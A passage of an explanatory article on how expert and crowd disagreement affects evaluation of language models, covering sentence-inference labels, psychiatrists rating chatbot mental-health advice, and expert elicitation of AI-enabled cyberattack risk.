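| Codebook | Models' accuracy |
|---|---|
| First version | 53.4% |
| Rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol without experts | 53.1% |
| Rewritten from experts' answers to questions (best version) | 60.5% |
| Rewritten from experts' labels and reasons | 64.9% |
| Experts' own version after six months | 57.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol had information about where the models disagreed, but its rewrite of the codebook without expert help did not improve accuracy. It had no information about which side of a disputed boundary the experts would choose. The experts' labels and reasons helped most on the ten labels that had divided the models most, where the weighted F1 score rose from 0.30 to 0.57. On the ten that had divided them least, it rose from 0.66 to 0.73.

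These results don't show that three hours could have replaced six months of work. The experts did the three-hour task after finishing the project, so they were passing on judgments that had taken them months to form. They had also produced the labels used to score the task, and they did it last, after two others on the same codebook. He and colleagues didn't test having the experts explain their labels for 120 randomly chosen remarks, so nobody knows how much of the gain came from choosing the disputed ones.

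## Sentence inference with many labels for each item

Three coders are too few to show whether a text divides people 60 to 40 or 90 to 10. For one task, natural language inference, researchers have collected enough labels per item to tell the difference. The labeller reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second ("entailment"), contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). Most labellers are crowd workers, not experts, and earn at most about five cents per pair, but the task requires little beyond ordinary English.

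For example, a photo caption describes a woman sitting on a bench with headphones on. The first five labellers judged whether it follows that she is listening to music. Three said it did, and two chose neutral. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, then asked 100 more people, and 93 chose neutral.

The pair comes from a collection called SNLI. Crowd workers read photo captions and wrote three sentences for each: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false (*SHALA-LLM*, 2026). A similar collection, MNLI, uses a wider range of speech and writing.

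### What a hundred labels add

To build ChaosNLI, Nie and colleagues collected 100 new labels for each of 3,113 pairs from the two collections. On each of these pairs, only three of the five original labels had agreed. About 40% of applicants failed a test of five easy pairs, and the researchers later removed others using hidden checks. The remaining workers were right on about 92% of pairs with a nearly unanimous answer, so a few dissenting labels on any pair may be mistakes.

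The new majority differed from the old one on 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. To see how stable the new majorities were, Nie and colleagues had a second crowd label 200 pairs from each collection, with 100 new labels per pair. The table compares that crowd's majority with RoBERTa-large, the most accurate of the models they tested on these pairs.

| Answer key | RoBERTa-large | Second crowd's majority |
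|---|---|---|
| SNLI, original five labels | 74.9% | 77.5% |
| SNLI, 100 labels | 78.7% | 94% |
| MNLI, original five labels | 67.4% | 66% |
| MNLI, 100 labels | 63.5% | 86% |

RoBERTa-large was slightly better than the majority opinion of 100 people when judged by the original MNLI key, but 22 points worse when judged by the larger panel. The original key hid nearly all of the model's weakness, perhaps because the model had learned from other labels in the same collections and picked up their quirks.

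When Nie and colleagues sorted the sentence pairs by how much the 100 labels varied, the models' accuracy fell from about 90% where people agreed most to about 50% where they agreed least. The lower figure is close to chance, because always giving the most common label would have scored 54% on SNLI and 46% on MNLI. Noise in the answer key explains less of this fall than it would with a small panel, because the majority label from 100 people is much more stable.

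A single crowd worker would also do badly on the most disputed pairs. One pair describes a person gliding under a huge parachute and asks whether the person is falling to safety. The crowd split 50–50 between entailment and neutral, so one more worker would have an even chance of matching whichever label counted as correct. The models' error rate was highest on such pairs, but it was probably close to that of one more worker. Nie and colleagues didn't report the second crowd's accuracy at each level of agreement. Those figures would show how much better a good predictor of majority opinion could have done.

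### Newer models on the same pairs

Published scores on ChaosNLI have not improved since 2020, though language models have. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models that reason before answering. The models' accuracy was 75–78% on the SNLI pairs and 61–69% on the MNLI pairs, about the same as RoBERTa-large. RoBERTa-large had been trained on about 900,000 labelled pairs, while the seven were general-purpose models. They are far smaller than the leading models of late 2026, which might do better. Reasoning raised accuracy for all seven models on SNLI but lowered it for five on MNLI.

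The link with disagreement has persisted too. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested six models from Meta and Mistral. Accuracy fell as the crowd disagreed more about the label, most clearly for the larger models. The smallest Llama model was right on only about half of the pairs overall, so its accuracy had less room to fall.

Madaan and colleagues also examined 40 MNLI answers from the largest Llama model that had been marked wrong, and found some ambiguity in every one. In one pair, the first sentence says that you could annex Cuba but "they wouldn't like that", and the second says that annexing Cuba is a great idea. The model answered neutral, as did 31 of the 100 crowd workers, but the other 69 chose contradiction. Madaan and colleagues also noticed ambiguity in some answers marked correct but didn't count how often, so the 40 cases alone can't show that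 ambiguity caused the errors. However, replacing the original MNLI labels with the crowd's majority did raise the middle-sized Llama model's score from 58% to 68%, with its answers unchanged.

Human disagreement only modestly predicts which individual sentence pairs models get wrong. In *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves*, Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez (2025) trained many small models and recorded the share that got each ChaosNLI pair wrong. The rank correlation between that share and the spread of human labels was 0.33–0.40 on SNLI and 0.12–0.22 on MNLI. The correlation would probably be higher across all of SNLI and MNLI, because ChaosNLI leaves out the pairs on which the original labellers agreed.

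### Separating mistakes from real variation

A hundred labels show how people divide but not which of them misread the question. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, tried to find out by asking for reasons. They took 500 MNLI pairs from ChaosNLI and recruited four trained annotators, mostly master's students in computational linguistics. (The analysis by Chew and colleagues described earlier uses the same pairs.) The procedure had three steps:

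1. Each annotator gave every pair one or more labels, or "I don't know", and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. This produced 1,933 labels with reasons and took each person about 26 hours.
2. At least a month later, the annotators saw all the labels and reasons without names, including their own, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. This took another 15 hours each.
3. A label counted as a mistake if nobody who had given it still accepted their own reason.

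In one pair, the first statement is that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for each preprinted insert, and the second is that inserts can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose neutral because a low price doesn't show what the highest price is. One chose entailment and one chose contradiction, but both later rejected their own reasons, so only neutral remained of the three labels.

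The annotators had given 878 labels (counting each label once per pair), of which 129 (15%) were mistakes by this definition. Removing them reduced the average number of labels per pair from 1.76 to 1.50. Much of the variation was therefore real, at least in the annotators' own opinion. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.35 to 0.50. It rose to 0.69 when Weber-Genzel and colleagues instead kept only the labels whose reasons at least two of the other three annotators accepted, but removing unpopular labels is bound to increase agreement.

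The definition relies on people recognizing their own mistakes. Two colleagues accepted the argument for contradiction in the newspaper example even though the person who wrote it had abandoned it. Some annotators may also have changed their minds after reading a persuasive reason for another label, which doesn't necessarily mean their first label was a mistake.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues then tested several ways of ranking the 878 labels from most to least suspicious. They scored each ranking by average precision, which would be 100 if all the mistakes came first.

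| Labels ranked as most suspicious | Average precision | Mistakes in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7 | 15 |
| Chosen by the best older automatic method | 22.8 | 24 |
| Given the least plausible reasons, according to GPT-4 | 31.3 | 46 |
| Given by the fewest of 100 crowd workers | 32.5 | 35 |
| Given by the fewest of the four annotators | 40.8 | 42 |
| Approved least often by the other annotators | 46.5 | 47 |

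Of the 100 labels GPT-4 ranked as most likely to be mistakes, 46 were mistakes, almost as many as in the top 100 from the annotators' colleagues. Unlike the older automatic methods, GPT-4 had the written reasons to work from. But at least 43 of the other 54 labels were valid ones on pairs with more than one valid answer, so deleting all 100 would have removed nearly as many legitimate minority readings as mistakes.

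A current model might separate the two better than GPT-4, which is now several generations old. *EVADE* (2025) uses language models both to write explanations and to check them, which would avoid most of the 41 hours of work per annotator.

### Dividing error between the model and the task

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, propose a cheaper way to estimate how much of a model's error comes from an ambiguous task. Two new annotators label a small sample using the model's instructions, and the method measures the task's ambiguity by how often their labels differ from the answer key. If the annotators differ from the key on a share h of items and the model differs on a share m, the method divides m into hm/(h + m), which it attributes to the task, and m²/(h + m), which it attributes to the model. It does this separately for near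 misses and for larger errors on an ordered scale.

Xu and colleagues tried this method on four education tasks, such as rating the grammar of sentences written by language learners. OpenAI's GPT-5 made fewer errors than the much older GPT-3.5, and nearly all the improvement was in the part of the error attributed to the model. The part attributed to the task changed by less than one percentage point. They take this as evidence that the method works.

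The formula would produce much the same result whatever caused the errors. Suppose people err on 10% of items and a better model reduces the error rate from 40% to 30%. The part attributed to the task falls from 8% to 7.5%, and the part attributed to the model falls from 32% to 22.5%. The formula therefore attributes 9.5 of the 10 points of improvement to the model, even if the improvement came entirely from handling ambiguous items better. When a model errs exactly as often as people do, the formula also attributes half of the errors to the model, although the model's excess error is zero.

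The formula also does not measure whether people and the model err on the same items, which would be better evidence of a shared cause. In datasets such as VariErr, where annotators have checked their own reasons, researchers could instead count a model's answer as wrong only if no annotator stands by that label.

### Predicting where people will disagree

A model might be useful even on ambiguous items if it could predict how people's answers would split. Ni and colleagues tested this on hate speech, emotions in online posts and the helpfulness of chatbot replies, but not on sentence inference. For each item, a model predicted what share of people would choose one answer over the other.

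They scored the predictions in two ways. For the "variance correlation", they calculated the variance, p(1−p), from the human share and from the predicted share, then correlated the two across items. This measures how well the predictions separate disputed items from clear ones, but not whether they put the majority on the correct side. If 20% of people call a post hateful and the model predicts 80%, both variances are 0.16. "Distributional alignment" is the gap between the predicted and human shares, averaged across items. For that post, the gap would be 60 percentage points.

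Ni and colleagues tried 60 settings, combining five model sizes, three approaches to reasoning, prompts with and without five worked examples, and two ways of getting a prediction. In 95% of comparisons, asking the model directly for a percentage gave a better variance correlation than sampling ten answers and counting them. Sampling predicted the majority's answer better.

Models trained with checkable rewards, earned by solving problems with a single verifiable answer, usually did worse on the most disputed items. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step usually helped. The table averages the reported gaps on those items across the five datasets.

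| Average gap on highly disputed items, in percentage points | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, immediate answer | 26.0 | 24.3 |
| Ordinary model, step-by-step reasoning | 21.1 | 23.8 |
| Model trained with checkable rewards | 24.6 | 26.4 |

These results are all poor. Ni and colleagues chose items where the minority's share was between a third and a half, so always predicting 50% would never be off by more than 16.7 points. The models weren't told that the items were disputed, and they tended to predict too much agreement or the wrong majority.

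The harm from checkable rewards also did not appear in every test. Without examples, the models trained directly or indirectly through such rewards did slightly better on average than ordinary models that answered immediately. On randomly chosen items, they came closer to the human shares than ordinary models in 62% of comparisons. All of them belong to the DeepSeek-R1 family from early 2025. Only the largest was trained with checkable rewards, and the smaller ones learned by imitating its output.

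To look for a cause, Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which the largest model of each kind made different predictions. In 85% of these, the model trained with checkable rewards assumed that everyone would apply the guidelines the same way, while the ordinary model allowed for how people's backgrounds might affect their answers. Longer reasoning rarely helped.

Chen and colleagues found something similar in sentence inference. With reasoning, most models gave the three labels probabilities closer to the shares of the crowd that chose them. But when the researchers gave one model's written reasoning to another, the reasoning almost entirely determined which label the second model ranked first and had little effect on how it divided the remaining probability. On MNLI, the choice of reasoning explained 99% of the variation in accuracy but only 9% of the variation in distance from the crowd's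 shares. The choice of model reading it explained 83% of the variation in distance.

### Asking a model to flag contested items

Suppose a researcher uses a model to pick the 200 posts out of 1,000 that will divide people most. For ordinary models reasoning step by step without examples, Ni and colleagues found an average variance correlation of 0.36 for hate speech and 0.12 for ambiguous emotions. If actual and predicted disagreement both follow bell curves, the model's picks would include about 72 of the 200 most disputed posts for hate speech and 50 for ambiguous emotions, compared with 40 for a random selection. The picks are a reasonable way to decide what to review first, but most of the disputed posts would still be among the 800 that the model didn't pick. Some of the shortfall may come from noise in the human labels, since many posts had only a few labels.

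The wording of the request matters. Ni and colleagues point out that a model can rightly be completely confident about what the majority will say even when 40% of people disagree. It is better to ask directly for the percentage who disagree. Disagreement between models isn't a dependable substitute, since its correlation with human disagreement was about 0.2 on SNLI and between 0 and 0.16 on MNLI in Mickus and colleagues' study.

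Researchers who have thousands of items with several labels each can train a small model on them. One such model reached a variance correlation of 0.55 on hate speech, compared with 0.46 for the best prompted model. The trained model reached only 0.02 on chatbot replies. Whether researchers train a model or prompt one, people still need to label a random sample to catch disputes the model missed, as in Nakamura and colleagues' procedure for ambiguous texts.

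Mickus and colleagues also found a small group of sentence pairs that most of the models got wrong even though people largely agreed on them, so even a perfect forecast of human disagreement would not identify these pairs.

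## Clinicians rating the safety of mental-health advice

When the annotators of sentence pairs reviewed their own reasons, they withdrew about one label in seven. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated chatbots' replies to people in distress. They often disagreed, and when interviewed about their ratings, they described different ideas of what good advice is.

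The researchers made up the messages, which covered ten risks, including suicidal thoughts, delusions and ADHD. They varied how serious the problem was and how openly the writer described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2, all since superseded, wrote 90 replies each. Psychiatrist A treats children and adolescents and had 4 years of experience, B treats adults and had 13, and C treats both and had 8. All three had trained in the United States. After a 90-minute practice session, each of them rated all 360 replies on eight qualities, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written them.

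Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the replies. An ICC below 0.40 usually counts as poor. It was highest for active listening (0.295) and lowest for boundaries (0.087), which covers how clearly a reply explains the chatbot's limits and when to see a professional. Krippendorff's alpha was also highest for active listening (0.209) and lowest for boundaries (−0.203).

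The researchers measured disagreement on each topic by the average distance of the three ratings from their mean. It was largest for replies about hallucinations (0.602) and suicidal thoughts (0.598), and smallest for ADHD (0.461). Ratings of 4, 4 and 5 give a distance of 0.44, and ratings of 3, 4 and 5 give 0.67, so the topics differed only modestly. But seven of the ten most disputed replies were about suicide or self-harm, which made up a fifth of all replies. Disagreement also depended on the source of the reply, and on boundaries it was greatest for GPT-5.

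### Strict raters and disputed replies

On boundaries, clinician C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, while clinician A gave only 3s, 4s and 5s. Jafari and colleagues stress that C gave a 2 in 163 of the 170 cases where A gave a 4. But C gave a 2 to 92% of all replies, so knowing that A gave a 4 barely helps predict C's score. Most of their disagreement is a constant gap between C's lower scores and A's higher ones.

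A constant gap between raters can also make alpha negative. If one rater always gave 4 and another always gave 2, they would disagree on every reply, but pairing their marks at random would produce disagreement only about half the time. Alpha would be 1 − 1/0.5 = −1. Jafari and colleagues take their negative alpha to mean that when one psychiatrist scored a reply high, the others scored it low. The positive ICC contradicts this, because it means the ratings tended to rise and fall together, if only slightly.

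If the gap between two psychiatrists' ratings is the same for every reply, it can't help identify the replies a model got wrong. Subtracting each psychiatrist's average before comparing the ratings would show which replies the psychiatrists disagreed about more than usual, but Jafari and colleagues don't report this analysis.

Agreement on the severity of harm was also close to chance, but the psychiatrists' average ratings were 4.3, 3.9 and 4.7, on a scale where 5 means no foreseeable harm. When nearly all replies seem fairly safe, the ratings vary too little to show much agreement. Jafari and colleagues misread high scores as more harm and conclude that C thought the replies the most dangerous, but by their own rubric C thought them the least dangerous. If C had used the scale backwards, C's average would mean that the typical reply was likely to cause death or irreversible harm. C was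 therefore strict about disclaimers and empathy but relaxed about harm, whereas the paper describes C as the strictest rater throughout.

### Why the psychiatrists disagreed

In the interviews, A said the first question was whether a reply could hurt someone. B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold reply would make them close the chat. C emphasized culture and circumstances.

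Their answers about boundaries are the clearest evidence of differing standards. Neither A nor C had misread the replies, but they wanted different things from a chatbot. C gave high marks only if the chatbot explicitly said that it was an AI and not a professional, because a chatbot can't know how isolated users are or whom else they might consult. A was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

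The rubric probably widened the gap between their scores. A 4 requires a "clear role statement", while a 2 is for replies that have no disclaimer and stray into diagnosis or treatment plans. A reply that recommends a doctor and makes no diagnosis but has no disclaimer fits neither description. As with the political scientists' codebooks, clearer wording might have brought the scores closer, though A and C would still have disagreed about what chatbots should do.

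The raters also disagreed partly because they lacked information about the user. B pointed out that raters have to imagine the person receiving the reply, and may imagine different people. Giving all three raters the same description of the user would show how much this matters, but Jafari and colleagues didn't try it.

Experts who interpret context can look worse than a model that relies on explicit statements. In *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (2026), mental-health experts and three models classified strains in the relationship between therapist and client. The models matched the answer key's broad categories every time, and the experts matched them 73% of the time. According to the researchers, the experts scored lower because they relied on contextual cues that fitted several labels, while the models matched explicit statements to a single label.

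### When the average is nobody's opinion

Suppose four psychiatrists rate a reply to a man who has hinted at suicide. The reply sympathizes and invites him to say more, but doesn't mention a crisis line. Two call it dangerous and give it a 1, because he may need help at once. The other two call it good and give it a 5, because they think a hotline number would end the conversation. The average is 3, which suggests a mediocre reply, although none of the four rated it that way.

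Now suppose a second model acts as a judge and rates the same reply:

| Judge's rating | Error against the average | Distance from the psychiatrists who gave 1 | Distance from the psychiatrists who gave 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

A judge that answers 3 has no raw error, although no psychiatrist gave that rating. It also seems more accurate than the psychiatrists. Each psychiatrist's rating is 2.67 points from the average of the other three, while the judge's is 0.67 points from that same average, so its excess error is 0.67 − 2.67 = −2.

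None of the biologists estimated 100 wolves in the mountains either, but their average of 100 could still have been close to the true number. B told the interviewers that "there's no blood test for a good response," and if the psychiatrists differ only in their standards, there is no true rating for their average to approach.

Developers who use average ratings to train a chatbot can also miss a warning. A reply rated 1, 5, 5 and 5 averages 4, which is higher than the 3.75 for a reply rated 3, 4, 4 and 4, even though one of the four psychiatrists thinks the first reply is dangerous. That reply might still be the better one, but choosing it requires deciding how much weight to give a minority's warning.

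In Stanford's July 2026 article on the research, *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing*, Jafari says that averaging even 1,000 experts wouldn't get any closer to the ground truth. It would make the average more repeatable, though. If the ICC for one rater is r, the reliability of an average of n raters is nr/(1 + (n − 1)r). For boundaries, this rises from 0.22 with three psychiatrists to about 0.9 with 100. A second panel of 100 would rank the replies in much the same order, but the ranking would still blend A's standard with C's. The researchers also polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference, who split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness. This suggests that the original three weren't unusual, but it doesn't explain why psychiatrists disagree.

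### What to report instead

If a boundaries score below 3 counts as a failure, the chatbots failed at least 92% of the time according to C and never according to A. Someone would have to choose a standard before either number could be called the error rate.

Researchers can still report the share of experts who would object to a reply. In the example, that share is 50%, but with only four psychiatrists the 95% confidence interval runs from 7% to 93%. With 100 psychiatrists evenly split, the interval would run from about 40% to 60%. A small panel can therefore show that some experts object, but not how common the objection is.

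A simple agreement rate is less informative than it seems because it includes agreement by chance. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71–77% of the time. If two clinicians each independently called a random 80% of replies desirable, they would agree 68% of the time.

Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their standards before they start rating, then keeping the ratings for each standard separate. Whether a reply meets a standard is sometimes a factual question. For example, anyone can check whether a reply says it comes from an AI, so a model has a single error rate on that standard.

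They also suggest that strong disagreement should trigger human review or more conservative behaviour from the chatbot. Review makes sense, but the experts disagree partly about what counts as conservative. Some psychiatrists would consider it cautious to send every troubled user to a hotline, while B might worry that users would leave and not try again.

### Models that judge advice

Few studies have tested whether models judge advice less well where clinicians disagree. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues, 2026), clinicians compared replies from two versions of a chatbot, and a model did the same while playing 50 patients. The model generally matched the clinicians' majority more often when that majority was larger, but noise in small majorities would produce the same pattern.

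Leaving out ties, the model matched the majority on safety 71.6% of the time, compared with 80.0% for a held-out clinician. On overall preference, the model matched the majority 70.3% of the time and the clinician 65.5%, but only because the model picked the same version of the chatbot every time and most clinicians preferred that version. Beikzadeh and colleagues don't give the held-out clinicians' scores for each size of majority, so readers can't tell whether the model's excess error rose or fell with disagreement.

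Agreement also depends on what the experts are judging. In *Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?* (2026), experts agreed at close to chance level about which therapy-style replies they preferred. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts agreed well on how far a reply soothed the user (kappa of 0.80) but much less on how far it endorsed the user's views (0.40). Two model judges had kappas of 0.63 to 0.72 with the experts' average on every quality tested, which is lower than the experts' agreement with each other on soothing but higher on endorsing. The researchers warn that the higher figure doesn't show the models were better, because an average is easier to match than one expert's ratings.

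### Imitating one expert at a time

If experts have different standards, a model could learn each expert's standard separately. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tried this with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, and nine experts who had scored business proposals. Before training, the model's score exactly matched the expert's between 2% and 34% of the time, depending on the expert. Training on a few of each expert's scores raised that range to 22–46%.

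Lin and colleagues conclude that the model's standards are much further from some experts' than from others'. But accuracy here counts only exact matches, so a model that ranked every proposal as the expert did but always scored it one point higher would get 0%. An accuracy of 2% is worse than random guessing on a ten-point scale, so a constant gap like the one between A and C may explain much of the low accuracy.

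They also used a technique that alters a small part of the model, giving it a description of the expert's background and sometimes the expert's written criteria. Adding the criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts. This may be because people can't fully put their standards into words, which is also a reason to be careful with the psychiatrists' interviews, since they took place after the rating. But researchers developed the technique to change facts a model has learned, so it may be bad at teaching standards.

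When experts rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. Lin and colleagues don't say how many scores they compared, and the percentages are consistent with as few as eight scores. Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists rated each reply only once, so some of the apparent difference in their standards could be the same kind of drift.

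### Standards with better support

In Stanford's article, co-author Nina Vasan describes the psychiatrists' differing standards as equally valid. That may be a fair description of A's and C's standards on disclaimers, but some replies are still unacceptable. The rubric's example of the worst score for correctness is a reply that claims cold plunges cure psychosis and tells someone to stop taking their medication.

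Ratings can also show large differences in quality. The Washington Times (2026) describes a study in which psychiatrists gave ChatGPT 79 statements that a person with psychosis might make and 79 ordinary ones. *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* reports that all three versions of ChatGPT tested were much more likely to respond inappropriately to the psychotic statements.

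Clinicians can agree fairly well when the criteria are specific. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians checked each simulated conversation for things like a direct question about suicidal thoughts or a suitable crisis resource, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.77. The clinicians all worked for the same company, Spring Health, and received feedback along the way, so some of the agreement may come from shared habits. Clinicians could also agree that a chatbot followed a rule but disagree about whether the rule is right.

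Even so, the most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale. It accounted for 63 of the 229 conflicting pairs of ratings, or about 5% of all pairs. Under the scoring rules, a single serious failing determines the rating, so two clinicians with the same philosophy can give opposite ratings if they disagree only about whether one crisis resource was adequate.

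Training moves people towards the experts' answers. *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2025) reports results collected from a test in which people rate possible replies to suicidal patients. The score is the total distance from the average ratings of a panel of suicide experts, so lower is better. A course in suicide intervention improved American counsellors' average score from 54.7 to 41.0. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 36.7 in 2024. These results support the idea that some replies are better than others, although a course could instead teach only the experts' conventions.

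Evidence about what happens to users would be more convincing. In a survey of more than 2,000 psychiatrists by the American Psychiatric Association (2026), 86% supported evidence-based standards for AI mental-health apps. Part of the dispute between A and C is factual, and a trial could test it by adding C's reminder to a random half of conversations. If the reminder drove people away without making them more likely to see a professional, C's rule would lose much of its support. If it drove people away but also made them more likely to see a professional, psychiatrists would still have to decide which effect mattered more.

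## Risk experts estimating cyberattacks and sea-level rise

By 2100, measurements will show how much melting ice has raised the sea, whereas no later event will show which psychiatrist had the right idea of good advice. But coastal planners need an estimate now. Researchers often get one through expert elicitation, a structured procedure for collecting numerical estimates, with ranges, from experts. A standard version is the Delphi method, developed by the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. Each expert first makes an estimate alone and writes down the reasons. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts then revise their estimates. In the variant that *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes, the experts also discuss their first estimates before making the second, and the researchers combine the results mathematically.

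A three-round Delphi study usually takes three to four months. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tried replacing the experts with a language model playing several "personas". For questions about cyberattacks they used five, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Each persona received the same briefing and gave an estimate with reasons. The same model also played the facilitator, summarizing the estimates without attributing them, and each persona then revised its answer. One such panel answered five questions in five minutes for $1.69. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) were keen to test simulated experts because real ones are scarce and expensive, but some worried that nobody had shown the method to be valid.

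### Probabilities and open-ended quantities

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, asked nine cybersecurity experts how AI would change ransomware attacks on small companies. Ransomware locks a victim's data until the victim pays. The experts saw ten estimates for a world without AI and revised each one for five levels of AI ability, each defined by the hardest test problem the AI could solve. Some estimates were probabilities, such as the chance that one stage of an attack succeeds. Others were open-ended, such as the number of criminal groups, the number of attacks each group attempts in a year and the damage per attack.

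The experts' estimates varied much more for the open-ended quantities than for the probabilities. This variation grew as the AI became more capable, while the variation in the probabilities stayed about the same. Murray and colleagues put the same questions to five personas on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model also differed more from the experts on the open-ended quantities, where its estimates were up to 70% lower, than on the probabilities, where its estimates were within 6% of theirs on average.

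Murray and colleagues caution that the experts' estimates of probabilities may have varied less because a probability can't exceed 1. That limit may also have narrowed the gap between the model and the experts on these estimates. Most stages of the attack already had a 50–80% chance of success without AI. An estimate that starts at 80% can rise by a quarter at most, while the number of criminal groups could rise tenfold.

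A logarithmic scale, which measures gaps as ratios, makes open-ended quantities easier to compare. Lorenz and Fritz repeated the study with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, both since superseded. These are the final medians for the most capable AI:

| | Without AI | Experts | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

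Opus 4.1 estimated 500 more attempts than the experts did, and 145 more groups. Relative to the experts' estimates, however, the gap was larger for groups (5.8 times the experts' estimate) than for attempts (2.3 times).

The equivalent for probabilities is to compare odds. Claude Sonnet 4.5's largest gap on a probability was 15%. If the experts' estimate was 90%, the model's was 76.5%, which lowers the odds of success from 9 to 1 to about 3.3 to 1. That 64% drop is almost as large as the 70% gap on open-ended quantities. If the experts' estimate was 40%, the same gap would lower the odds by only 23%. The size of the contrast between probabilities and quantities therefore depends on how close the experts' probabilities were to 100%.

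The choice of average matters too, because a few experts gave very high numbers. In the first round, the mean estimate for the number of groups was 52 among the experts and 27 for GPT-5.1. The final medians were 30 for the experts and 27 for GPT-5.1. The model's estimates look far too low in the first comparison but close to the experts' in the second.

The three models also differed from the experts in different directions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimates of open-ended quantities were often well below the experts', GPT-5.1's were slightly below on the two quantities in the table, and Opus 4.1's were far above. Disagreement among the experts was some indication that a model might diverge from them, but not of the direction.

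The experts disagreed about the number of groups partly because they didn't know what keeps new ones out of the criminal market. If new groups mainly lack technical skill, AI could supply it. But some experts thought the main obstacles were money and reputation, and pointed out that one ransomware operation had asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 listed obstacles of this kind at about the same rate but gave very different estimates, so reading their reasons wouldn't have shown which model was closer to the experts.

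### Two groups that each agreed

An earlier pilot study shows how much experts' estimates can depend on which other experts they talk to. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), Murray, Papadatos and colleagues asked experts how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with an AI's help. Forecasters had put the chance at 25% without AI. The experts worked in two separate groups and considered five AIs, each able to solve a harder test problem than the last. The averages below come from the individual estimates that Murray and colleagues published.

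| Fastest human team's time on the problem | Group A | Group B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 1 |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 14 |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 9 |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 25 |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 34 |

The average gap is 16.6 percentage points. The experts' disagreement about this probability rose steeply with the AI's ability, which didn't happen with the probabilities in the ransomware study. One likely reason is that a starting point of 25% leaves much more room for estimates to rise.

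The experts in each group ended up almost unanimous. On the last problem, the three remaining members of Group A answered 70%, 70% and 75%, and the two remaining members of Group B both answered 38%. Anyone who had run only one group would have concluded that experts agree. Discussion seems to have produced some of this agreement. One member of Group B cut an estimate from 75% to 30% after the first discussion, and another later wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to focus less on how hard a problem was and more on how closely it resembled a real network.

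Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so an AI that could solve such problems would help them a lot. Group B essentially replied that real attacks are messier than the test problems. Better evidence about how test results carry over to real attacks could settle this. But the experts also asked how well defended the target was, how much time the criminals had and whether the AI could solve the problem every time or only once. Murray and colleagues noticed that people were making different assumptions and excluded two experts who had misunderstood the question. The gap between the groups therefore probably reflects both missing knowledge and ambiguity in the question.

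When Lorenz and Fritz gave the same task to simulated panels, GPT-5.1 differed from Group A by 5.0 points on average and Opus 4.1 by 12.8. They point out that GPT-5.1 was closer to Group A than Group B was, which differed from it by 16.6 points. GPT-5.1 must therefore have differed from Group B by between 11.6 and 21.6 points, so its raw error depends heavily on which group supplies the reference answer. With Group B as the reference, Group A's error is 16.6 points, so GPT-5.1's excess error could be anything from −5 to +5 points.

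The models' estimates diverged most from Group A's on the third problem, where they ranged from 51% to 61%. The two human groups were only 9 points apart. Some experts had remarked that problems like this take a long time because they are tedious rather than hard, and the models may have given the long solving time too much weight. The experts' disagreement would not have singled out this problem, because the standard deviation of their final estimates was 6.8 points, compared with 8.1 on the problem before and 14.0 on the one after. Lorenz and Fritz nevertheless describe the variance among the experts as high, and suggest that the misleading time also explains it.

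### Estimates for distant dates

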